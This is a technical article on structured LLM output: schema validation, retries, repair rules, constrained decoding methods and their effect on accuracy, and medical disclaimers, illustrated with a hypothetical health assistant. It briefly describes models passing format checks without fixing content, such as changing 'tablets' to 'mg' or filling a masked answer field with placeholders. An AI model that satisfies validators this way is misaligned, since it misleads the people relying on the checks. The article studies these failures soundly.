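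The programs in these experiments ran but did the wrong thing, and an error message often gives little indication of how to fix that. A schema validator can usually report what would have passed. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, measured the value of that information in a text adventure game, where a model wrote a list of commands and the software rejected impossible ones. Every retry prompt included the rejected list. A 14-billion-parameter model won 28% of 50 games when the only feedback on that list was a general error message. Adding the position and text of the bad command raised this to 36%, and also listing up to 12 commands that were possible at that point raised it to 72%. Feedback in plain prose worked about as well as feedback in labelled fields.

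A sensible retry message for the health assistant is therefore "`dose_unit` must be mg, mcg, mL or null; give the dose in that unit". With a small model, it is probably safer to leave the failed output out of the prompt. None of these studies tested such a message on schema failures, but there is good evidence that models can act on format errors. In Verma's study, none of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts passed, but 451 of the 475 cases passed after the model received error messages.

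However, a list of permitted values also makes it easy to pass without fixing the content. A schema validator would accept "one or two tablets" with the unit changed to "mg", whereas a retry in the adventure game counted as a success only if the model won.

### When the schema is wrong

One of the ten outputs that never passed in Shen's study had the unit mg/kg/hour (milligrams per kilogram of body weight per hour), which doctors use for drips. The schema permitted only mg, ml, g, mcg and "units", so the check rejected the output every time.

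Suppose the output prescribed 0.5 mg/kg/hour for a 70 kg patient, or 35 mg every hour. If the model keeps the number and changes the unit to mg, the record shows a dose of 0.5 mg. If it does the arithmetic and writes 35 mg, the record still needs a frequency, and the shortest interval on Shen's list is four hours, so the patient would get a quarter of the intended amount.

More retries make this worse. If each draw has probability a of passing with the right content and probability b of passing with wrong content, the wrong share of outputs that eventually pass is b/(a + b), however many draws it takes. For an ordinary question with a = 0.87 and b = 0.02, that is 2.2%. For the drip, a is zero because no valid output is right. If b = 0.05, the software ends up with a wrong dose 5% of the time with a single draw, 18.5% of the time with up to four draws, and always with unlimited draws.

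The remedy is to change the schema so that it includes the unit and can record continuous doses. Until then, the failed output is the best one available, and a person should read it.

In 102 of Shen's 106 failures, the first error was a value outside the allowed list or in the wrong format. Some models wrote BD where the schema required BID, though both mean twice a day, or put "CPT_" in front of a billing code. A list of equivalents would fix those without another model call. Shen did not test whether any output was clinically correct, so the 99.0% covers only structural compliance, and some retries may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

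### Keeping the earlier output

That risk matters most when the failed output had only a small fault, such as a missing warning. Some systems therefore keep the earlier output and replace it only if the new one is demonstrably better.

Xia (2026), in *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning*, started with one model's answers to 1,319 arithmetic word problems. 58 of the answers were wrong. Fixed checks flagged 508 answers for signs of trouble, such as an equation that doesn't add up. A stronger model then wrote up to three new solutions for each flagged answer. The software accepted a new solution only if it passed further fixed checks, including whether its working supported its final number.

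In the main run, the guarded version fixed 17 wrong answers and broke none. When the stronger model instead solved every problem again with no guard, it fixed 13 answers and broke 47, so accuracy fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. The guarded version needed 1,498 calls, only 14% more than solving every problem once. In reruns, however, it broke a few correct answers. The checks also rejected some good repairs, accepting only 17 of the 25 correct solutions the stronger model found for wrong answers.

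Vaccarino and colleagues applied a similar guard to formal specifications, which another program then solves. Their software runs fixed checks on a specification, gives the model any errors found, and keeps the model's rewrite only if it runs and has fewer errors than the previous version. It also rejects some suspicious changes, such as a rewrite that gets a better result by loosening the problem. Because the number of errors has to fall each time, the process can't return to an earlier version.

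Across five benchmarks and four models, these guarded rewrites broke 1.3% of the specifications that had been correct. When a model reviewed and rewrote its own specifications, it broke 11.8%, more than it fixed. Most of the improvement came from replacing the self-review with fixed checks, which raised accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points with the guard in place both times. Adding the guard to the self-review raised it by only 1.1. Fixed checks can still miss a specification that omits a requirement, because it can run without raising an error.

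In the health assistant, counting errors isn't enough to catch a bad retry, because changing "tablets" to "mg" without converting the number reduces the count from one to zero. For the output without a warning, the software can also compare the numbers in the old and new answers. If the retry adds the warning but changes 4,000 mg to 400 mg, the software should keep the old answer and insert the warning by rule. This comparison doesn't work for the "tablets" error, because a correct retry has to change the numbers. In that case, the software needs to check the new dose against a source such as the leaflet.

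### What repair and regeneration cost

Suppose that 1,000 of the health assistant's outputs fail because of a code fence and have no other format error, and another 1,000 fail because they give the unit as "tablets". The developer allows two informed retries, which succeed as often as Shen's did. Each call takes two seconds. Among outputs that pass, 2% contain an error that no check catches. Among those that pass after a retry for "tablets", 10% do, because some retries change the unit without changing the number. Both percentages are invented.

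| Response to 1,000 failures | Extra calls | Average delay | Outputs that pass | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip the fence | 0 | None | 1,000 | 20 |
| Regenerate fenced outputs | 1,274 | 2.5 s | 906 | 18 |
| Replace "tablets" with "mg" | 0 | None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Regenerate "tablets" outputs | 1,274 | 2.5 s | 906 | 91 |

Regeneration has no advantage over repair for the fence, since 2% of passing outputs are wrong either way, but for "tablets" the repair ruins every output.

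Regenerating a failed output costs nc + sF on average, where n is the average number of extra calls per failed output, c is the cost of a call, s is the share of failed outputs that still fail after the retries, and F is the cost of having a person deal with one of those. A repair makes no calls but may add undetected errors. If it raises the probability of an undetected error by d compared with regeneration, and each such error costs H, the repair is cheaper when dH < nc + sF.

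If each call costs one cent and a pharmacist's review costs $5, regeneration costs about 48 cents per failed output, 47 cents of which goes to reviewing the outputs that never pass. If an undetected dosing error costs $100, repair is cheaper only if it adds fewer than about one error per 200 repaired outputs. Stripping a code fence easily meets that standard, but guessing a unit adds far too many errors. A realistic cost for a dosing error would make the standard much stricter.

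It makes sense to run the safe repairs first and call the model again only for outputs that still fail. *Self-Correcting Structured Output in Spring AI 2.0* (Tzolov, 2026) shows how to do this with a small converter that strips code fences and works alongside Spring AI's retries.

The delay depends on the kind of retry. Fresh draws can run at the same time, so three take little longer than one, though the developer pays for all three. Informed retries have to run in sequence because each uses the error from the previous attempt. In either case, the validator needs the complete output, so Spring AI does not support streaming when validation is on. The user therefore waits for the whole answer even if the first attempt passes.

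### When the retries run out

Spring AI stops after three attempts by default, and developers can change the limit. The evidence doesn't support a single best limit. Shen's third retry fixed nothing. In Arimbur's study, the first two of four repair rounds produced 76% to 95% of the gain. Yuvraj Verma also advises stopping after about two retries, but in Verma's study those retries produced only 46% to 53% of the gain.

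Developers can set the retry limit by logging how many outputs pass at each retry and stopping where that number approaches zero. They can also stop early when the same field fails in the same way twice.

Changing the retry method may help more than repeating it. The models in Ray and Goyal's game won no more games with eight calls than with four when the only feedback was a general error message. The software in *Failing to Explore* allows up to 20 silent retries, then up to five with an error message, and then ends the task.

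Once the software reaches the limit, it can show a fixed message, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, or pass the case to a person. Shen proposes human review for the 1% that remained but did not test it. The software should not release the last failed output or fall back on a repair rule that would have been unacceptable at the start.

When a task has several steps, a few cases that use up their retries can hold up a lot of work. In Verma's three-step program, 948 of 973 runs finished. Claude Haiku 4.5 finished 142 of 166 runs and used 9.36 attempts per finished run, when the minimum is three. GPT-4o mini had only one unfinished run, which broke a rule about identifiers that wasn't in the original prompt. Reviewers of such cases need the authority to change the prompt and the schema as well as the output, or the next prescription in mg/kg/hour will fail in the same way.

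## Enforcing the format while the model writes

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format while the model is still writing, whereas repair and regeneration start with a finished output that has failed. The health assistant can't begin with a code fence, because the first character has to be `{`. It also can't give "tablets" as the unit, because that isn't a permitted value. But the model still has to fill in the unit field, even when no permitted value fits.

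### How masking works

The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid output and no others. Part of the health assistant's grammar might look like this:

```text
output -> { "answer": string, "dose_unit": unit, "sources": list, "warning": string }
unit   -> "mg" | "mcg" | "mL" | null
```

Four steps then produce each token:

1. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
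2. A parser tracks where the text stands in the grammar and works out which tokens may come next. The grammar permits a token if at least one valid output begins with the text so far followed by that token.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. This is masking.
4. The remaining probabilities usually add up to less than one, so the software divides each of them by their sum. This is renormalising. The software then draws a token from the new probabilities, or takes the most likely one.

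If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and V is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability of a permitted token t is q(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every u in V.

Suppose the model has already written "one or two tablets every four to six hours" in the answer and has just opened the quotation mark in the unit field. With invented probabilities, and treating each unit as one token, the next step looks like this:

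| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| mg | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
| mL | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| mcg | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The object now gives a dose of one or two milligrams four times in five. A repair rule that replaces "tablets" with "mg" makes the same mistake, but it leaves a failed output in the log, whereas masking leaves none. The model cannot output null either, because it has already opened a quotation mark. A simple precaution is to add a value such as "other" to the permitted list, so that the model has a truthful option, and to send any output that uses it to a person.

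Masking handles the missing warning better. The software blocks the closing bracket until the `warning` field is there, so the model has to write a warning. If the schema fixes the exact wording, the result is the same as inserting a stock warning. Masking also works with streaming, because the software never has to take back a token that the user has seen.

### What masking can't enforce

Masking keeps the text valid at each step, but OpenAI warns that the output can still break the format if the model reaches its token limit or refuses a request. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with and without masking. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, which still leaves about one in thirteen invalid. Truncation probably caused many of these failures, but the figures don't separate it from other faults.

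The exception for refusals is useful because if the grammar didn't allow them, the model would have to put its refusal in the `answer` field or invent a dose.

Masking also enforces only the rules that the decoding software supports, which is largely why some constrained decoders did so badly on the 9,558 real schemas. Other rules can't be written in a context-free grammar, the usual kind for this purpose. For example, such a grammar generally can't require a count to equal the number of items in a list of any length. A separate validator therefore still has to check the finished output.

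### How each method changes which answers appear

Masking, rejection and repair can all guarantee the same set of valid outputs but produce them in very different proportions. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between masking and rejection with strings of five binary digits, where any string that starts with 0 must be all zeros. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

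Suppose the model picks each digit with equal probability, so that each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32.

**Rejection sampling** draws whole strings until one is valid. It is equally likely to keep any valid string, so 00000 has probability (1/32) / (17/32) = 1/17, or about 6%.

**Masking** permits both digits at the first step, so the string starts with 0 half the time. After a first 0, the grammar permits only 0 at each of the remaining four steps, and renormalising raises its probability from 1/2 to 1. The probability of 00000 is 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1/2.

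How often each string appears after repair depends on the repair rule. If the rule turns every invalid string into 00000, the model writes one of the 15 invalid strings with probability 15/32 and 00000 itself with probability 1/32, so the final output is 00000 with probability 15/32 + 1/32 = 1/2.

| Method | Probability of 00000 | Probability of each string starting with 1 | Average number of strings drawn |
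|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1/17 | 1/17 | 1.9 |
| Masking | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1 |
| Repair to 00000 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 1 |

In this example, masking and the repair rule give exactly the same distribution. A repair rule that instead changed the first digit of each invalid string to 1 would reduce the probability of 00000 to 1/32, which is lower than under rejection sampling.

Only rejection sampling preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid strings, and it does so even when retries are limited. With four draws, the software gets no valid string about 5% of the time, but the strings that pass still follow those probabilities. This holds only if every draw uses the original prompt, because adding an error message changes the probabilities.

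Suppose half the health assistant's outputs state the dose in milligrams and give the right unit. The other half state it in tablets, and their unit field has the probabilities in the table above: "tablets" nine times in ten, and a wrong but permitted unit otherwise. Rejection sampling accepts 50% + 5% = 55% of outputs, of which 5/55, or about 9%, are wrong. Masking and a rule that changes "tablets" to "mg" both accept every output, and half of those are wrong.

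Rejection works better here because it discards the answer along with the unit. It would work no better if the model always wrote "tablets" or if its milligram answers were wrong.

### Correcting the distribution

The ideal correction would multiply each candidate token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would produce a valid output. In the binary example, that chance is (1/2)^4 = 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The adjusted weights for the first digit are 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 and 1/2 × 1 = 16/32, which renormalise to 1/17 and 16/17. Every string then has the same probability as under rejection sampling.

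The aim of grammar-aligned decoding is to generate outputs in these proportions. With a real grammar, calculating the chance exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so every practical method either estimates it or does without it.

One method, ASAp, initially assumes that every permitted beginning can lead to a valid output, then subtracts probability whenever it finds an invalid continuation, as Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*. In the binary example, one draw of 00000 reveals all the dead ends after 0, so the next draw has the right probabilities. On real grammars, ASAp can need thousands of samples. It also doesn't improve the first output, so it is a poor fit for an assistant that answers each question once.

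Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a method based on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of techniques that reach a target distribution through many small random changes. It starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point, and has the model write a new ending, also with masking. It then either keeps the old output w or moves to the new one w′. The probability of moving is

min(1, [P(w′) × q(w given w′)] / [P(w) × q(w′ given w)])

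where P is the model's own probability for the whole output and q is the probability of proposing one output from the other. The second factor compensates for outputs that masking proposes too often.

The simplest version always rewrites the whole output. In the binary example, it always accepts a move from 00000 to a string starting with 1, because masking proposes 00000 sixteen times as often as each of those strings. It accepts the reverse move one time in 16. If 00000 currently has probability a, its probability after the next step is a/2 + (1 − a)/32. Starting from 50%, the probability is 27% after one step, 6.9% after five and 5.9% after ten, which is almost exactly 1/17.

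Ten steps required ten extra generations, far more than rejection sampling's average of 1.9 draws. The method makes sense when valid outputs are rare. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to generate test files for SQLite, a database program, and only two of 500 unmasked outputs fitted the grammar. They used files from each method to start a fuzzer, which looks for bugs by running a program on many altered inputs. In an hour, the fuzzer reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches with files generated by masking, 29.9% with ASAp's files and 33.7% with files from the best MCMC version. That version was not the closest to the model's distribution, so closeness to the distribution is only a rough guide to usefulness.

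A programming example shows more directly how masking can lead a model to the wrong answer. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a call that calculates the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The model's first choice, `matrix_rank` (57.4% probability), no longer exists in PyTorch 2.0. Its second choice, `linalg.matrix_rank` (19.2%), was correct.

With masking, the model still began with `matrix`, because other functions start that way. The software blocked `rank` only after that, so the probability of `matrix_power`, a different operation, rose from 0.2% to 57.7%, making it the most likely result.

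When `matrix_rank` turns out to be invalid, AdapTrack goes back and recalculates the probability of starting with `matrix`, which falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. It keeps that start with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise tries another. Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 code files from GitHub that call older TensorFlow functions. Masking improved on no constraint but missed many calls that the model could have gotten right. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B produced the right call in 21.7% of cases without a constraint, 35.6% with masking and 49.3% with AdapTrack.

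MCMC and AdapTrack can both replace text the model has already written, so neither suits streaming. SHIM, from Özgü and colleagues, avoids replacing text by estimating in advance how likely each token is to lead to a valid output. For each grammar, the model writes 1,000 outputs without masking, and the software labels each by whether it parses. A small classifier then learns to predict the label from the parser's position, the partly written word and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each permitted token's probability by the classifier's prediction.

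Özgü and colleagues measured how far each method's distribution was from the target with KL divergence, Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the target distribution and Q is the method's. It is zero when the two match, and about 0.47 for masking in the binary example. Across 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the average was about 0.16 for masking, 0.04 for a simple version of SHIM and 0.35 for ASAp, which had a limit of 100 samples per grammar. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, masking 3.0 and ASAp 16.6. The simple version was closer to the target than masking on three of four database queries and further away on the fourth.

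These are good results for so little extra work, but the experiments didn't test whether more of the outputs were correct. SHIM also needs enough valid examples to learn from. At the rate in the SQLite experiment, 1,000 outputs would include about four valid ones.

*GrammarRL* moves the work into training. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on their own masked outputs. The reward was higher when the original model assigned the output a high probability and when it could reconstruct the input from the output. The reconstruction reward discourages generic answers that lose information. The training used no labelled examples and raised scores on three tasks by an average of 9.8 points over ordinary masked decoding, with no extra computation per output. Unlike the other methods, it changes the probabilities the model itself assigns, so it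 doesn't aim to reproduce the proportions that rejection sampling would give.

### Does requiring a format make answers worse?

Whether the distortion matters for an ordinary JSON object depends on how much of the model's probability the mask removes. If the model would have written valid JSON anyway, the mask removes almost none. But asking for JSON may itself make the model reason less well, with or without masking. Four studies from 2026 measured these effects, and their results seem to conflict.

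Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of masking. They gave models competition maths, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, first with no mention of a format, then with a request for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and finally with the same request plus masking. They gave credit for a right answer even when the output broke the format.

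Asking for the format alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points in the six open models, which have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Better decoding methods could therefore recover only the smaller part of the loss, at least on tasks like these.

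When the models had to use a format, 71% of their outputs were also shorter than the free answer to the same question. Right answers most often turned wrong where the length changed most. This is consistent with the model skipping some of its working to fill in the fields sooner.

Recent closed models did much better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average with the request than without it, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. Masking for JSON did not generally harm the three newer models either. But when GPT-5.4 nano wrote XML with masking, its maths score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained it for masked JSON only.

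Very small models can lose more accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray gave 1,000 simple problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% of answers were right. When masking allowed only a short object with the answer, every output was valid but only 11.0% of answers were right. The share of outputs that were both valid and right fell only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. Masking mostly replaced invalid outputs with valid but wrong ones, which rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. It would therefore lose many right answers only for a developer who could otherwise recover them from broken JSON.

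One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate with masking because it was so bad at writing JSON without it.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) did not use masking and instead examined how demanding the request was. The main experiment used 100 hard maths problems and a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, verified steps and a final answer. In a control prompt, Fan asked for the same things in ordinary prose.

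| | Step-by-step answer | Detailed prose | Long JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku lost accuracy mostly because of truncation. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of its JSON outputs, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back to 84.0%. GPT-4o mini never hit the limit and gained almost nothing from a higher one, so the template must have interfered with its reasoning in some other way.

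Fan argues that a format lowers performance only a little when a model has capacity to spare, but a lot when the task is near its limit. In line with this, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, though a difference of seven problems could be chance. The result for Sonnet is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated a test with the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the first run. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service, but Sonnet's scores with shorter templates stayed the same, so a real weakness with long templates is also possible.

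### Where the studies conflict

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) give the strongest defence of masking. They tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters with masking on and off, keeping the prompt and required format the same. Accuracy never fell with masking on, and it often rose.

They also prove that, for a fixed prompt and fixed model reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of the right answer Y if the grammar permits it. At each step along Y, masking divides the model's probability for the next token of Y by Z, the total probability of the permitted tokens. The probability of Y after masking is therefore P(Y), its probability before masking, divided by the product of all the Zs. Each Z is at most 1, so the result is at least P(Y).

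This is consistent with the binary example, because the proof compares masking with unconstrained writing, while the example compares it with rejection sampling. If the right answer is 10110, its probability is 1/32 without a constraint, 1/32 with masking and 1/17 with rejection sampling. Masking doesn't lower that probability, but it moves all the probability of the invalid strings to 00000.

The studies differ most in what they compare and in how they treat an answer inside a broken output:

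| Study | What changed | Right answer in an invalid output | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, request | Free answer to requested format | Counts as right | −3.9 points for open models |
| Lee and colleagues, masking | Requested format to masking | Counts as right | −1.6 points for open models |
| Ray | Requested JSON to masked short answer | Reported both ways | −8.7 points if it counts, −1.0 if not |
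| Fan | Free answer to requested long JSON | Counts as right | −0.6 to −36.2 points on hard maths |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Requested format to masking | Counts as wrong | No loss, and some large gains |

Much of the gap between the first and last teams comes from scoring. Gemma 2 9B scored 86.7% on arithmetic problems in JSON with masking and 0% without it, because only 0.2% of its unmasked outputs parsed. Some of the failures Nguyen and colleagues describe were valid objects inside a code fence, which a simple repair would have recovered. Where nearly all outputs already parsed, enforcing the format changed little or nothing.

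Their other gains came from giving the software more information about the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Llama 3 8B, reasoning freely before its final JSON, scored 53.6% with or without masking for the JSON format. When masking also required exactly four letters, the score rose to 71.0%. Sometimes the model had listed the right letters in its reasoning but then dropped or repeated one in the answer, and the length rule corrected these errors.

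The health assistant's list of units is a rule of the same kind, and it helps when the right unit is on the list. When the right answer needs a unit that isn't listed, such as tablets or mg/kg/hour, the proof's condition fails and masking can only produce a wrong answer. A faulty checker can likewise block a correct program. On one set of programming tasks, masking with a type checker lowered StarCoder2 7B's score from 56.7% to 52.1%, a drop that Li and colleagues attribute to the checker's limitations.

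Two studies of Claude Haiku 4.5 agree when their schemas are similar. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas with a field for reasoning and a field for the answer, and Haiku's score did not drop. Fan's study found a 36-point drop, but when Fan tried a short schema with one reasoning field, Haiku scored 90.3%, slightly above its free-form answers in the same test.

A result from Ray is harder to reconcile with the proof. A 1.5-billion-parameter model turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the model was only asked for JSON, all its outputs were valid and 91.5% were right. When masking enforced the same object, all were still valid but only 48.0% were right, and nearly every error was a wrong duration. Masking should have had almost nothing to remove if the model was already writing valid entries.

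Something else must have differed. The decoding software may have allowed only one kind of spacing or field order, or the validator may have ignored text around the unmasked object. Ray doesn't identify the cause but reports that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different program did the masking. Developers should therefore compare masked and unmasked answers on their own system, even if both always pass schema validation.

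### Answering first and formatting afterwards

All four studies found that models often do better if they can work out the answer before they have to format it. The simplest way to allow this is to give the model the question in one call, with no mention of a format, and have it put the answer into the required structure in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that using two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

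Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply improved results in 43 of the 72 cases, by more on average, but worsened them in 11. On writing tasks, the scratchpad didn't reliably help, but making two calls recovered part of the lost quality for most models.

A single call can also be enough without a scratchpad. In Fan's version, the prompt tells the model to reason in prose and then write the JSON. Haiku scored 82.0% this way, against 54.3% when it had to reason inside the long template and 89.0% with no template. Nguyen and colleagues left the reasoning unmasked and turned masking on only for the final object, which added fewer than 15 tokens. On the last-letter task, with the length rule in force, Qwen3 1.7B scored 65.2% this way and 9.8% when it reasoned inside masked JSON. The difference was much smaller for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, at 95.7%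 against 93.3%, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside the JSON.

An even easier change is to put a short reasoning field before the answer field. GPT-4o scored 17.0% on Fan's maths problems when the schema had room only for the answer, and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. The order matters because a model can't use reasoning it hasn't written yet. Forced function calls have the same problem. GPT-4o mini scored 10% when it had to reply with only a function call, compared with 60% when it could answer freely.

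The extra reasoning is probably worthwhile for a dose calculation with a small model, but probably not for simple extraction, such as copying a date from a letter.

Even when the model answers freely first and formats the answer afterwards, it can still write "mg" for "one or two tablets" if the masked object must contain mg, mcg, mL or null. But the software can now compare the object with the unconstrained answer. It can require every number and unit in the object to appear in that answer, apart from conversions it can calculate itself. Here "mg" doesn't appear, so the software can reject the object before the app records a dose.

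## What an added warning does for readers

One of the health assistant's failed outputs gives the correct dose of paracetamol, the correct unit and a source, but no warning. A fixed rule can insert the stock warning so that the output passes the check. Stripping a code fence also makes an output pass, and it solves the whole problem because the fence was the only fault. The developer required the warning, however, so that people would check with a pharmacist before taking a tablet. Inserting it doesn't change whether the answer is correct, and it helps only if people read it and act differently.

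Apart from any legal duty to warn, then, the value of this repair depends on what readers do with it.

### Where to put the caution

The developer can put the same sentence on every output, add a warning chosen for the topic, or have the model write the answer again with the caution inside the advice. For paracetamol, the results might look like this:

| Kind of warning | What the user reads |
|---|---|
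| Fixed sentence | The original answer, then "This is general information. Ask a pharmacist or doctor before you take a medicine." |
| Triggered by topic | The original answer, then "Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol. Count them towards the daily limit." |
| Regenerated answer | "...no more than 4,000 mg in 24 hours, including any cold or flu remedy that contains paracetamol. If you weigh less than 50 kg or have liver disease, ask a pharmacist how much you can take." |

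The fixed sentence is the easiest to check, because the validator can look for the exact text. Its weakness is that it gives the reader no information about this particular answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is wrong, given that it has a warning, is

P(wrong | warning) = P(warning | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(warning)

When every output has the warning, P(warning | wrong) and P(warning) are both 1, so P(wrong | warning) equals P(wrong). A reader who knew that 2% of the assistant's answers are wrong would still put the risk at 2% after reading the warning. The warning can only help readers who had overestimated the assistant or forgotten that it makes mistakes.

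A warning triggered by topic can be more informative. Suppose 10 of 100 answers about children's doses are wrong, as are 10 of 900 answers on other topics. If the software adds a warning only to the answers about children's doses, 10% of the answers with a warning are wrong, which is a good reason to check them. But half of the wrong answers have no warning, and readers may assume that an answer without one is safe. The software also has to recognise the topic, and a rule that looks for the word "child" will miss "my six-year-old".

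Letting the model decide when to add a warning doesn't guarantee better targeting. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. Across the cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer was almost uncorrelated with the share that were potentially harmful.

Regenerating the answer puts the caution in the same passage as the dose, where someone with liver disease is less likely to miss that the dose may not apply to them. It also requires another model call and may introduce new mistakes. The software can compare the numbers in the old and new answers, but it has to allow additions such as 50 kg, and the comparison can't show whether 50 kg is the right threshold. Regenerating seems the best of these options for readers, but none of the experiments below compared a regenerated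 answer with one that had a warning sentence added.

### How often models write their own warnings

The repair rule runs only when the model leaves the warning out. How often that happens depends on the model, but even more on what counts as a warning.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 medical questions from common internet searches and sent each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. Explicit medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

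Sharma and colleagues searched for disclaimers using regular expressions, which match variations of a phrase, and also reviewed answers by hand. They looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Advice to see a doctor did not count, because it doesn't describe the model's limitations. By that standard, the health assistant's stock warning would probably not count either.

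The starting figure of 26.3% comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and most of its disclaimers were on mental health questions, where 80.7% of answers had one. On medication safety and drug interactions, the figure was 0.3%, so questions like the one about paracetamol had almost no disclaimers to begin with. The later figures are averages across models that differed widely. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%.

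Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, counted advice to see a professional as well as disclaimers, and got nearly the opposite result. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patients' messages to four models, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which was in both studies, gave no disclaimers in Sharma's test, but 89% of its answers to Reis and colleagues contained explicit or urgent advice to seek care. The questions also differed, since Reis and colleagues chose messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms. All four models gave stronger advice in more urgent cases, which a fixed sentence can't do.

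In *Curbside Chatbots* (November 2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues measured warnings under both definitions, though only for mental health. They wrote 19 cases in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative and the patient, and collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. A language model labelled 85% of the answers as advising the reader to consult a professional and 11% as stating that the answering model was unqualified. The second rate varied widely between models. Twenty-one models included such a statement in less than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. GPT-5.6 Sol advised practically every patient to see a professional and almost never mentioned its own limits.

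The labelling model's figure of 85% may be somewhat high. When people checked a sample of 200 answers, they found advice to see a professional in 74% of them.

The averages of 0.97% and 11% don't show a recovery, because the studies asked different questions and counted disclaimers differently. Those differences can greatly change the rate for even a single model. Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in 80.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mental health answers, whereas Flathers and colleagues found them in 24% of its answers to relatives, 12% to patients and 4% to clinicians.

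The wording of the requirement therefore largely determines how often a developer's software has to add a warning. Without special prompting, most answers from most current models will fail a rule that requires a "not a doctor" statement, so the software will add the sentence nearly every time. If the rule accepts advice to see a professional, the software will seldom need to add anything to answers for patients with symptoms.

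### Asking readers whether the warning mattered

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small one at the end, a bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. After each text, people rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted it, how likely it was to be correct, and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion. The analysis used 378 of these sets of ratings.

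| Disclaimer | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small, at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold, at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

Placement had no statistically significant effect. In the top row, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even though the texts had no disclaimer. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier texts, or just choosing a number near the middle of the scale. Either way, most of each score in the other rows can't be a response to the disclaimer on that text. With so few people and such a noisy question, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of placement.

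The paper's full title adds that AI disclaimers "create overconfidence", but the data don't support this. Todkar would need to show that people trusted the texts more with a disclaimer than without one, and more than the texts deserved. The results compare trust by subject and by the presence of persuasive language, but not by the presence of a disclaimer, and the experiment didn't vary the texts' accuracy. The claim comes from written comments, including one from a person who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. That reaction is plausible and worth testing.

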